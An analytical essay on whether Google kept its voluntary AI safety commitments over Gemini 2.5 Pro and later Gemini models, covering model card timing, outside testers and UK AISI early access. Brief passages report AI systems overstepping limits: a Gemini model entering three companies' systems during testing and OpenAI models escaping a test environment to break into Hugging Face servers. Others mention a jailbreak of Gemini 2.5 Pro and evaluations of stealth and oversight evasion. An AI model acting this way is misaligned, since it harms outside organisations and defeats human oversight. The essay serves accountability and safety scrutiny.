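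The duty to report is weaker. The list of best practices in the preamble includes only the heading of White House commitment 6, on capabilities, limitations and uses. It omits the paragraph beneath, which contains the promise of a report for each significant release and the references to safety evaluations and adversarial tests. TIME described the signatories as pledging to "publicly report" capabilities and risk assessments, but the preamble's clause does not mention risk assessments.

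Critics could still cite the phrase "current best practices". If the best practice in 2025 was to publish a safety report with the model, Google fell short of it. Some evidence suggests that it was. TIME reported that GPT-5 and other recent OpenAI launches came with same-day reports, and Thomas Woodside, whom thezvi quotes, contrasted Google with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both published fairly detailed system cards. But the practice of two companies, one of which had recently departed from it, is a weak basis for a deadline that the text doesn't state.

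#### The duty to test

In paragraph I, the organisations undertake to assess the risks of a frontier model at several stages, "including before deploying" it. This timing requirement applies only to the assessment. A company could test a model thoroughly before release, publish nothing for a year and still comply with paragraph I, though it would have difficulty complying with other clauses.

Google says it tested the model before release, but the statement it gave Nolan and Kahn in April does not mention the Frontier Safety Framework tests. The evidence for when those tests took place is the sentence in the April model card that placed Google's evaluations before release, and no one outside Google has confirmed it.

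Paragraph I also does not define what counts as assessing a risk. Google could point to the confidence it drew from its tests of Gemini 2.0, and inferring risk from earlier tests is arguably a form of assessment. That argument is less convincing for a model whose coding ability Google advertised as "a big leap over 2.0", because a large improvement might make the older results a poor guide.

PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the background document to the letter, claims only that the late report violated the "spirit" of paragraph I. That seems right. A missing report is a reason to doubt that a company finished its tests, but it doesn't prove that the company skipped them. Slow drafting or internal approval would cause the same delay, and thezvi attributed Google's silence to "operational incompetence" rather than malice or concealment.

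#### The duty to be open about testing

Paragraph VII requires "public transparency" on how a company carries out paragraphs I to VI. Paragraph I is about assessing particular models, so a general framework such as Google DeepMind's can hardly be enough. It describes what the company intends to do, not what it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But paragraph VII also sets no date for publication.

The paragraph has an exception that lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, interprets this as weighing how sensitive a fact is against how much the public would gain from knowing it. It may be that a commercially sensitive fact should still be public. Where full disclosure would be dangerous,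 Belfield suggests publishing a limited version and giving the rest to trusted bodies such as the home government.

Google's quoted statements do not rely on this exception, and Google would have difficulty relying on it. By 28 April it had published its hacking scores and its findings on weapons. These were as useful to a competitor or a criminal then as they would have been five weeks earlier, so they were presumably safe to publish in March too, if Google had them by then. Belfield also writes that a company already holds most of the information and that writing it up costs little compared with building the model. That paper concerns disclosure before training, but the point applies here as well.

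Google might reply that its approach had changed, which the Seoul preamble permits if an organisation publicly explains its reasons. Tulsee Doshi's interview of 3 April and the schedule in the first model card may be the closest Google came to explaining, but both came after the release, when people had already begun to complain.

### Whether an experimental release counts as deployment

The Seoul text does not define "deploy". Google has not published a definition in its answers to the letter either, so both sides are arguing from ordinary usage.

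#### The case that it does

The signatories' definition, which counts public access as deployment, follows from the purpose of the tests. A model that can help someone write malicious software can do so from the first day it is public, even if its maker calls it experimental. thezvi reported that someone well known for breaking AI safeguards got around those of Gemini 2.5 Pro "on the spot", and remarked that this was "a rather widespread release" for an experimental model.

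Google also treated the release as more than a trial. On the first day it offered the model to paying subscribers in the Gemini app and to users of AI Studio, its site for developers. It promised to publish prices within weeks for customers who wanted "scaled production use". Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind said this would be the first experimental model with billing and higher usage limits. A few days later, hundreds of millions of free users had access to it.

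Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared this in TIME to a carmaker that lets the public drive a new car and report back when the brakes fail. The comparison is unfair to Google in one respect, because Google says it had already tested the model. It is a stronger argument against the idea that a label can postpone a company's duty to its users.

#### The case for a staged release

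The letter understates the case for waiting to publish a full report. Models change during testing. Google released a new version in May, then another that it said would become the "generally available, stable version" a couple of weeks later. A full report on the March model would soon have described a version few people used, while a report at the end covers the version that businesses build on. A strict same-day rule might also lead a company to rush its tests or run only those it can write up in time. Public use also reveals faults that laboratory testing misses.

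This is a good case for a limited release, and Google showed two months later that it could run one. In May it announced Deep Think, an "experimental" mode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons for longer about hard problems. According to SecurityBrief, Google said it would take extra time for safety evaluations and expert advice because it was "defining the frontier" with Deep Think. Only trusted testers would have access at first. Google had also called a model "experimental" in March, but soon made that one available to everyone.

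Google's position is also inconsistent. It says it ran its safety tests before 25 March, so it treated that date as the one that mattered for testing but chose a later one for publishing. If an experimental release were not deployment, paragraph I would have allowed Google to release an untested model to hundreds of millions of people, and Google does not claim that it was allowed to do so. The staged release did not prevent Google from publishing early either. The short card came out on 16 April, two months before the stable version, and Google could have published a similar one in March if, as it says, the tests were complete.

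### Delays at other companies in 2025

OpenAI's report on Deep Research was just as late as Google's, and TIME reported much the same defence from OpenAI, that it had tested the product rigorously. OpenAI had agreed to the same July 2023 wording, so if Google's three-week delay broke commitment 6, OpenAI's may have too. OpenAI has a further defence, because Deep Research is built for one kind of task and may not be "overall" more powerful than the frontier. It also returned to same-day reports for later launches such as GPT-5. Google's lapse looks more like a habit, since thezvi complained that it had shared very little about Gemini 2.0 as well.

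The complaint about Meta was different. Nolan and Kahn reported that critics found its safety report for Llama 4, a model from the same spring, too short and lacking in detail. A company can publish a safety report on time and still tell the public little, which is a reason not to give the date alone too much weight.

xAI had the worst record of the four, since TIME reported that Grok 4 still had no safety report at the end of August. But xAI was not among the 16 companies that made the White House commitments, so it had never promised a report for each release. It had agreed to the Seoul commitments, and paragraph VII applied to it as much as to Google. The company that had promised least also published least, and Google attracted more criticism partly because it had made the more specific promise.

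### Verdict on each clause

On timing alone, Google did not break the letter of any of these clauses.

| Clause | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitment 6 | Broken in purpose | The clause has no date, but users went three weeks without the information it was meant to give them |
| Seoul preamble on public reporting | Kept, narrowly | It covers capabilities and limitations, not safety tests, and contains no deadline |
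| Seoul paragraph I, on testing | Kept, if Google's account is true | The duty is to assess risks before deployment, and Google says it did |
| Seoul paragraph VII, on transparency | Broken in purpose | Google withheld its results for five weeks without relying on the exception |

The verdict on commitment 6 is the firmest of the four, because the clause states its purpose and the words "public releases" cover an experimental model. The verdict on paragraph VII is more open to dispute, because nothing in the Seoul text rules out the view that transparency within a few months is enough. The verdict on paragraph I could change to Google's disadvantage if it emerged that the company had not finished its tests for dangerous abilities by 25 March and had no other adequate assessment of those risks. Google would then have broken the letter of that clause, which is more serious than publishing a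 document late.

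## Whether Google had to name outside testers and give the UK institute early access

The lawmakers' main charge is that Google did not disclose who outside the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the day their letter appeared, Google told TIME that UK AISI had received the model only after its public release, which led some commentators to also accuse Google of failing to give the institute early access. The two charges need separate answers because a company can give testers early access without disclosing who they are.

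### What paragraph VIII requires

In paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, as the UK government published them, the companies promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of "their AI models and systems", judging whether the company's safety framework is adequate, and checking that the company follows it. The paragraph lists governments, civil society, academics and the public as examples of external actors.

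Paragraph VIII includes the words "if at all", so a company can comply without using any outside testers, as long as it says that nobody outside the company has examined its models.

The two sides could reasonably disagree about whether a company must give this explanation for every model or only once, for its process as a whole. The signatories think it is required for every model, since they complain about a single release. Company practice supports this reading, because companies assess risks one model at a time, and a group that tested one model may never have seen the next. Whether a company follows its own framework also depends on what it does with particular models.

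The wording fits a general account somewhat better than a separate one for each model. It refers to "the process" in the singular and to models in the plural, and two of its three items concern the framework. The heading above paragraphs VII and VIII is about making companies' "approaches" to safety transparent. White House commitment 6, by contrast, expressly calls for a report on each significant release. Under the general reading, Google could comply by providing a standing description of its work with outsiders, without revising it for each model.

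The critics' quotations both omit the two items on the framework, which are the best evidence for the general reading. In the letter, PauseAI UK ends its quotation at "involved in the process", and PauseAI ends its own after "AI models".

However, the purpose of the paragraph favours the signatories, as the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. Google had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models, and the institute listed Google among the companies that had come forward for testing, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). Someone who knew only this might well have wrongly assumed that the institute tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release.

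On either reading, the letter's third demand goes further than paragraph VIII. Explaining how outsiders take part does not necessarily mean naming them, and the paragraph does not mention the "exact timelines" the signatories want. But paragraph VIII lacks paragraph VII's exception for commercial secrets, so Google could not use that exception to justify saying nothing.

### What Google disclosed about its testers

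Google took 157 days from the release to name any outside tester of the model.

| Date in 2025 | What Google disclosed about outside testers |
|---|---|
| 2–9 April | Nothing, although Fortune asked about the UK and US institutes |
| 16 April | Nothing in the first model card |
| 28 April | "Third party external testers", without names |
| 17 June | A section on external testing in the technical report, but no names and nothing on whether governments took part, according to PauseAI |
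| 29 August | UK AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, in answer to TIME |

A quick reader of the first card could have mistaken Google's own assurance evaluators for outsiders, because Google described them as people "who sit outside of the model development team". In the May edition, Google added the word "independently" to the description of their work.

In the longer card, Google left out the findings of testers from outside the company, even on chemistry, where they had done work that Google had not. The card included Google's multiple-choice scores in chemistry but no expert judgement of whether the model could guide someone through making a chemical weapon.

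The same card refers to outsiders twice more, but neither reference is to an outside test of the model. An unnamed vendor supplied 50 hacking challenges, which Google used in its own tests. A footnote names UK AISI as the maker of software that can run some of Google's hacking challenges. A reader could easily have missed that the institute might also be a tester.

By June, 12 weeks after the release, Google had disclosed more. In the technical report, it included a section called "External Safety Testing" and promised an account of what independent testers had "discovered". On the general reading of paragraph VIII, this brought Google much closer to complying. Google still did not say whether governments had taken part, although they are the paragraph's first example of external actors.

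The August disclosure supplied most of the missing information. The spokesperson told TIME that the outside experts included the three private testers, so Google's list was incomplete. TIME does not report when the three did their work or what they found.

Google also described UK AISI's checks as part of its "development process", which is odd for tests that began after the public had the model. The description makes more sense if Google counts development as lasting until the stable version came out in June. UK AISI might then have tested the model before what Google considers its full launch. Google did not make this argument in its quoted statements, and the argument would depend on the same narrow idea of deployment that the signatories reject.

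### Why the Seoul text does not clearly require early access

Paragraph I is the closest the Seoul commitments come to requiring outside tests before release. Companies "will" assess a model's risks before deploying it. The paragraph adds, in weaker terms, that these assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate".

This wording gives a company considerable discretion. "Should" is weaker than "will", and "as appropriate" lets the company decide when outside results are worth having. A duty to consider results also may not include a duty to obtain them. In the letter, PauseAI UK combines the two sentences into a promise to test models before deployment with outside input "as appropriate". That is a fair summary, but the words "as appropriate" still make a breach hard to prove.

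The paragraph gives three examples of outside evaluators: independent third parties, a company's home government, and other bodies that "their governments deem appropriate". Google's home government is the US government. UK AISI could qualify as an independent third party, or as another body if the US government deemed it appropriate. The text doesn't give it a right to early access, or to any access, to Google's models in either case.

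US government approval would have been easier to imagine under the Biden administration than under the Trump administration, which was in office when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. In November 2023 Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, said that the British and American institutes would work together "in lockstep", according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*.

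Two other passages help the critics only a little. In the introduction, the companies affirm "internal and external red-teaming" as a current best practice, which supports the view that some outsiders should test a frontier model, but they don't specify who should test it or when. Under paragraph VII, companies should share sensitive information with trusted bodies, including their home governments, but sharing information about a model is different from giving access to it.

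#### Whether the American institute tested the model

If the Seoul text gave any government a claim to test Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was the US government. Google did not answer Nolan and Kahn's April question about the US AI Safety Institute, and TIME's August article does not mention the institute. Neither article establishes whether the institute tested the model, either before or after release.

This gap has attracted less attention than the one about UK AISI, probably because British lawmakers wrote to a company with a British laboratory. But it matters more for paragraph I, because a test by the US government before release would be good evidence that Google had considered outside results. Without one, Google would have to show that other outsiders had seen the model early or that outside testing was not "appropriate" for its most advanced model.

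### The agreement at Bletchley

The stronger case for early access comes from promises that the British government says companies made in 2023. That June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies would share.

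The government did not make this a rule before the summit. In October 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended outside evaluation as a way to check companies' safety claims, but said the government was not "suggesting or mandating" any particular combination of practices.

#### What the published statement contains

The main record of the agreement on testing is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement dated 2 November. It names ten countries and the European Union, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. It lists Google and Google DeepMind separately, so neither could easily claim that the statement did not concern it.

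According to the statement, the participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers testing next-generation models together. Developers have a responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing". Governments have a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place, and these tests "should be conducted before and after" deployment.

This is clearer about timing than the Seoul text, but it makes governments responsible for outside tests. No company promises in the statement to hand over an unreleased model. The statement is also the chair's account of a discussion, and it describes participants recognising and acknowledging things more often than committing to do them.

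The UK government refers to governments overseeing tests of models "developed within their countries", whereas the Seoul definition depends on where a company has its headquarters. The UK government's wording gives it a better claim than the Seoul text does. Because Google DeepMind is based in London, the UK could argue that it was entitled to oversee tests of Gemini even though the laboratory's parent company is American.

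#### What ministers said the companies had promised

Ministers described a firmer agreement than the one in the statement. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models "before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the "privileged access" the UK already had to their models.

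A week later the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave MPs the strongest official account of the commitments. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) reports "commitments from companies in attendance" to work with the new institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing of their frontier AI models". It also says the companies would support independent testing of the "next iteration" of their models. Read narrowly, "next iteration" covers only each company's next release after November 2023, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came well after that. The sentence about pre-deployment testing is not limited to the next iteration.

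The companies' own statements were much vaguer. In the government's press release, Demis Hassabis called for a collective effort on "robust safety tests and evaluations" and said he was excited about the new institute, but did not mention giving it early access. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but was no more specific.

Later accounts disagree about who promised what, and when. *Safety first?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, says that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised pre-release access before the summit. Computer Weekly says that four major developers agreed to it during the summit. An informal understanding whose terms nobody published would explain these differences.

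#### How the companies behaved afterwards

In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four developers had not yet given the institute the promised access. The three were OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The fourth, Google DeepMind, had let the institute test before deployment.

The others had practical objections. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not go through separate procedures in every country and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Neither objection helps Google much, because it had already shown that it could give the British institute early access.

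The AI Security Institute gave a more favourable account of the companies. In a post about tests it ran in April 2024, it reported "real engagement" from leading companies following "the testing agreement at Bletchley". It also said it had tested one frontier model before deployment, but did not name the model in that passage.

MPs on the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were "concerned" by reports that the institute lacked access to unreleased models, according to Computer Weekly. The committee said this would undermine the institute's mission if true, and asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused access. In *MPs on AI*, Rowe says such refusals contravene the Bletchley agreement.

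The British government could have tried to settle the matter in Seoul, less than a month after Politico's story, but the text it announced there does not mention its institute or promise it any access. When Computer Weekly asked the department about mandatory commitments and the problems with access, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### Whether the letter understated the breach

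Some commentators who supported the letter argued that it was too mild. They considered Google's admission that UK AISI had no access before release more serious than the late model card. Testing models before release is a large part of the institute's purpose. They reasoned that if the company that had cooperated best in 2024 no longer allowed such testing, the institute had lost much of its value as a check.

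They also argued that Google had violated the spirit of paragraph I by withholding access, since outside results are meant to inform the decision to release. They thought that if Google had not given early access even to a government institute, it probably had not given it to anyone else outside the company.

The lawmakers could hardly have included the point about UK AISI in their letter, because it became public only on the day the letter did. They could have accused Google more generally of breaking the Bletchley agreement, but they relied on the Seoul commitments, a published text with Google's name on it.

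Google's best defence is that nobody has identified a promise it broke. The Seoul commitments leave outside evaluation to the company's judgement and give the UK institute no special role. The Bletchley statement makes governments responsible for arranging outside tests. A minister's description of a private understanding is weak evidence of its terms, especially when the minister wants to present the summit as a success.

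The documents support the reply, but it doesn't explain why Google stayed silent in 2023. The prime minister and his department said publicly that companies had agreed to testing before release, and Google was present. If Google thought this was wrong, it could have said so. It may have been reluctant to contradict a prime minister in public, or still negotiating what access would involve. Even so, Google benefited from the impression that it had agreed, and its early cooperation with the institute suggests that it understood the arrangement much as the government did.

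The commentators' inference about other testers is weaker. A private firm can work under a contract and a confidentiality agreement, while a government institute may need separate arrangements for security and for secret knowledge about weapons. Apollo Research, Dreadnode or Vaultis could therefore have had the model before 25 March even though UK AISI did not. Google could resolve the question by publishing the dates when each tester got access.

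### Verdict on the two charges

The signatories are mostly right about Google's silence on outside testers. Google fell short of paragraph VIII between the release and the end of August. Even a general account of its process should have covered the role of governments, and Google did not answer when journalists asked about that role. One sentence in the April model card would have been enough. PauseAI goes too far in calling this an explicit violation, since the paragraph has no deadline and does not clearly require an explanation for each model. Google's answer to TIME supplied most of the missing information, though it came late and only in response to a journalist.

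On early access for UK AISI, Google did not break the Seoul commitments. It probably did break the understanding reached at Bletchley, if ministers described it accurately, and it gave the institute less access than in 2024. The case that Google broke paragraph I of the Seoul commitments would be much stronger if it turned out that no outsider had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before the public could use it.

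## What Google has published with its later models

Since August 2025, Google has published a model card by the day of release for most of its leading Gemini models. The 22-day wait for Gemini 2.5 Pro's card looks like one of the last cases of an older practice rather than a slip. The best evidence is a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's list of these documents. The list has cards for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite but none for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google explains in the footnote that it released 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only".

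Tulsee Doshi gave the same explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, so she was probably describing how Google already worked. Google published a model card for 2.5 Pro once it left the experimental stage. Gemini 2.0 Pro never left that stage, and it apparently never got a card.

Google's practice changed before the lawmakers complained. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August 2025, the day Google opened Deep Think to subscribers and four weeks before the lawmakers' letter. Press criticism in April, PauseAI's protest in June and new legal duties may have contributed to the change.

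### Release dates and safety reports

Google lists the date it last updated each card, which may be later than the date it first published the card. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, is dated 27 June 2025, although the first card came out on 16 April. But if Google last updated a card on the model's launch day, the card must have existed by then. The card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, is dated 2 September 2026, which is also the launch date given by iClarified, a technology news site.

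In the table, a dash marks a point that remains unconfirmed.

| Model | First public access | First safety report | Days between | Outside testers named | Government access before public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | Four, in August 2025 | Not UK AISI; US unconfirmed |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | By 1 August 2025 | 0 | — | — |
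| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | By 18 November 2025 | 0 | Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode | UK AISI, according to Google |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | By 19 February 2026 | 0 | — | — |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | — | By 19 May 2026 | — | — | — |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | By 2 September 2026 | 0 | — | — |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Mid-October 2026 (vetted users from 30 September) | By 13 October 2026 | About 0 | UK AISI, by a UK minister | US government and UK AISI |
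| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 (vetted users from 28 October) | — | — | — | US government |
| Gemini 4 Neon | After Carbon | Launch day | 0 | None in the safety part of the launch post | — |

### Gemini 3 Pro in detail

Gemini 3 Pro is the best comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it was also Google's strongest model when it came out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives the release date as 18 November 2025 in *Gemini 3 Pro*. The group ranked the model first of the 147 it was then following, on an index that combines many benchmarks. By that measure, the model falls within even the July 2023 version of the White House commitments, which covers only models ahead of the industry frontier.

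Google also dates the model card 18 November, the same day it released the model. The model was not yet a finished product, and Google's safety documents call the tested version "Gemini 3 Pro Preview". In 2025 Google had published nothing about Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety until that model reached the preview stage, but the first release of Gemini 3 Pro was itself a preview. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind also promised more essential information than in earlier cards, including on training data and intended uses.

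Google DeepMind published the results on dangerous abilities separately, in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The cover gives only the month, November, so the report appeared at most 12 days after the model's release, compared with 34 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers risks from weapons, hacking, AI research and harmful manipulation. Google added an "exploratory approach" to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Google concluded that the model had reached none of the company's critical levels.

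Google also named its outside testers sooner. In its launch post for Gemini 3, it wrote that it had given early access to bodies such as UK AISI and had obtained independent assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. It had named the same four testers to TIME in August. Google DeepMind (2025) named the three private firms again on 11 December in a post about its partnership with UK AISI, but added "and more", so the list was still incomplete.

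A launch post is again an odd place for this information. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog complained that Google had not named the institutions that tested Gemini 3. The commenter accepted that careful outside reports take time, but saw no reason why known testers could not confirm the basic facts on release day. This seems reasonable, since a tester could confirm that it had examined the model and found no reason to stop the release, without revealing anything useful to a competitor or a criminal.

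Google also does not name the "external raters" it says red-team the Gemini app, according to MIT's AI Agent Index, which records what developers disclose about AI products.

### Less detail on the models that followed

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model as Google's most advanced for complex tasks. Google again published the card on time, but included much less information about dangerous abilities than it had for Gemini 3 Pro. Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google ran its Frontier Safety Framework tests on the model but published only a quick summary. The model crossed several alert thresholds, all of which Gemini 3 Pro had already crossed. On AI research and misalignment, Google reported improvements over Gemini 3 Pro but judged the model too inconsistent to have reached a critical level. It did not publish the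 details behind that judgement.

On *Frontier Safety*, the web page for its framework, Google DeepMind says readers can see the "full results" of its evaluations in its safety reports. In July 2026 the page offered only one such report, for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been out for about five months by then.

For its smaller Flash models, Google has sometimes relied on tests of a different model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* states that Flash is unlikely to reach any critical level because it is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which reached none. This is a better argument than the one Google made in 2025, when it drew confidence about Gemini 2.5 from tests of the weaker Gemini 2.0, because test results are much less informative about a stronger model than about a weaker one. But the argument only holds while each new Flash model is weaker than a model Google has fully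 tested, and the Flash line advanced from version 3 to 3.8 in less than nine months.

Some Flash cards are also incomplete on their own. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for acceptable uses and more on the model's limitations. Google updated the two cards about three weeks apart, so the information was probably not out of date.

In April 2025, Kevin Bankston criticised Google's plan to publish one full report per model family. Google now publishes something for every significant release, which comes closer to meeting White House commitment 6. But for a model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full report is still the one for an earlier model in the family, so his criticism still applies to the results that matter most.

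### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and kept it from the public for about two weeks. Only a vetted group of cybersecurity experts could use it at first, according to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google said it would collect their feedback before releasing the model widely, and that it was voluntarily giving the US government early access.

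This is close to what Doshi had said an experimental release was for, but with Argon, Google actually limited access.

The main safety documents came out around the time of the wider release. Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) on 13 October, and the model card has the same date. According to Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the card is 14 pages long and the accompanying safety report is 217. The longer card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had 17 pages.

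Part of the extra length covers outside testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on independent external testing and further sections on outside tests for weapons, hacking and manipulation, each about a page long. In the 2025 card, Google mentioned outside testers but didn't give their findings.

The findings are also more serious than those for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google wrote that, without safeguards, it could not rule out that Argon was approaching three thresholds:

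- Cyber Uplift Level 1, the hacking level for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning in 2025;
- the equivalent level for information that could help someone cause severe harm with biological weapons;
- a level for stealth and situational awareness, at which a model might undermine or evade human oversight.

Google published these warnings at about the time it released the model to the public, whereas the 2025 hacking alert came a month after release.

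On AI research, Google gave only a "likely no" in 2025. It later replaced this with an assessment of how much AI was automating its own laboratory's work. Google found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole, although AI was starting to take over some parts of it.

Mowshowitz welcomed the length of the report but found it frustrating because Google often gave scores without enough context for him to tell what they meant. He also accused Google of switching the comparison between two older models so that Argon always came out ahead. Google wrote that the red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds" but disclosed neither the results nor the thresholds, as with the "low violation rates" in the April 2025 card.

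Google said it "chose to expand" its reporting because models were advancing quickly and managing the risks required more "transparency and accountability to the public". Google could later reverse that choice. Mowshowitz similarly thought that the practical decisions of all the leading laboratories had been reasonable so far, but that none of them was willing to commit to anything.

### Carbon and Neon

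Google used the same phased approach for Gemini 4 Carbon, its next frontier model. It first gave the model to selected cyber defenders on 28 October, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model*. It later released Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers and paying developers, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. Carbon does not appear in a version of Google's model card list whose newest entry is from 5 November. Google was not necessarily late in publishing its model card, because Carbon may not have reached the public by then.

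Google introduced Gemini 4 Neon, a faster and cheaper model, after Carbon. It made Neon available to paying users on the day it announced the model, and linked to a model card in the announcement, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. The post gives many results from other organisations' benchmarks, including one by the security company Gray Swan on resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents. In the safety section, however, Google does not name anyone outside the company who examined Neon for dangerous abilities.

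### Testing by the British and American governments

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said on 12 October 2026 that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Argon. Vetted users had had Argon for 12 days by then, but the general public did not yet have access. The lawmakers define deployment by public access, so by their definition the institute got the model before release this time. It is less clear that its findings could have influenced Google's decision, since the tests were still under way a day before Google published its safety documents.

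British access to new models also depends on the US government. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. In September, UK AISI had disclosed that Anthropic said nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Narayan was confident that the institute would be able to test the newest models, but he acknowledged that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

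The reports do not name Google among the companies that received the request, and Google should not be blamed for a restriction its government imposed. But the episode shows how little the Seoul text protects the British institute. The US government, Google's home government under that text, had early access to Argon. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google also highlighted American government screening and pre-release testing when it announced Carbon.

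This is a marked change from spring 2025, when Google did not answer Fortune's questions about government testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The US government has since set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release, which gives companies a reason to publicize their cooperation.

### Later versions of the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times, with version 2.0 in February 2025, version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Version 3.0 came out 24 days after the lawmakers' letter, probably too soon for the letter to have shaped it much.

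The February 2025 version's short passage on disclosure mainly concerned governments. It said Google DeepMind would "aim" to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The passage would not have required a public report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached no critical level.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes involving outsiders as a core part of such frameworks, but only "where required or appropriate". This is close to "as appropriate" in paragraph I of the Seoul commitments and leaves the company about as much discretion, except where a law requires outside involvement. On its web page, Google DeepMind says it publishes its results in safety reports and model cards, but does not say how soon after a release.

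### Progress on the lawmakers' demands

Google did not address the letter's three demands in its August 2025 press statement, so its later conduct is the best guide to its answer.

Google has moved towards the signatories' definition of deployment in practice, but it has not made this a rule. It published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the first day, even though the model was a preview, and it had Argon's card ready by about the time ordinary users got access. However, Google's list still includes the footnote about Gemini 2.0 Pro, and the framework's general principles would not stop the company from releasing another "experimental" model to everyone without a card.

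Google has usually published a model card on release day, so readers can now reasonably expect one, but they cannot predict when, or whether, a fuller report will follow. Gemini 3 Pro's report appeared within 12 days and Argon's at about the time of its public release, but Google's framework page still had none for Gemini 3.1 Pro after five months. If Google had set a timetable, readers would have known in advance whether 3.1 Pro was due a full report.

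Google has moved least on the demand to name testers and give the dates of their tests. At launch, it named three private firms and UK AISI as testers of Gemini 3, a clear improvement on 2025, but did not say when they ran their tests. For Argon, the clearest public evidence of when UK AISI worked on the model is a minister's remark. Dates matter because a test that ends after a model's release cannot inform the decision to release it, as Google's own account of Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates.

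### The test incident of May 2026

Model cards also leave out much of what happens between releases. In May 2026, a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies while a contractor was testing it. The public learned of the incident about four months later through a press report, and Google confirmed it in September. In the meantime, Google published or updated cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash.

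It is hard to call this delay a breach of the pledges, because none of them sets a deadline for telling the public about an incident. White House commitment 2 concerns sharing information about risks with governments and other companies, which Google could have done privately. A company can also have good reasons to wait, such as giving the affected companies time to repair their systems, although four months is a long time for that.

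OpenAI was faster to disclose an incident that summer. In July, it said that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attack earlier that month. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI was not the first to reveal it either.

Google's handling of the May incident more closely resembles what it did in August 2025, when it told TIME which outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both times, it gave the public important safety information only after journalists had taken up the story. Google now publishes model cards faster, which has reduced the need for such reporting at launch but would not have brought the May incident to light any sooner.

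## The Frontier Model Forum and independent scores of company conduct

Google publishes its model cards sooner than it did in early 2025, but the dates alone don't show whether its voluntary pledges caused the change. The record of the Frontier Model Forum, which Google and its competitors set up to organise themselves, offers some evidence, as do outside researchers' attempts to score companies against their promises.

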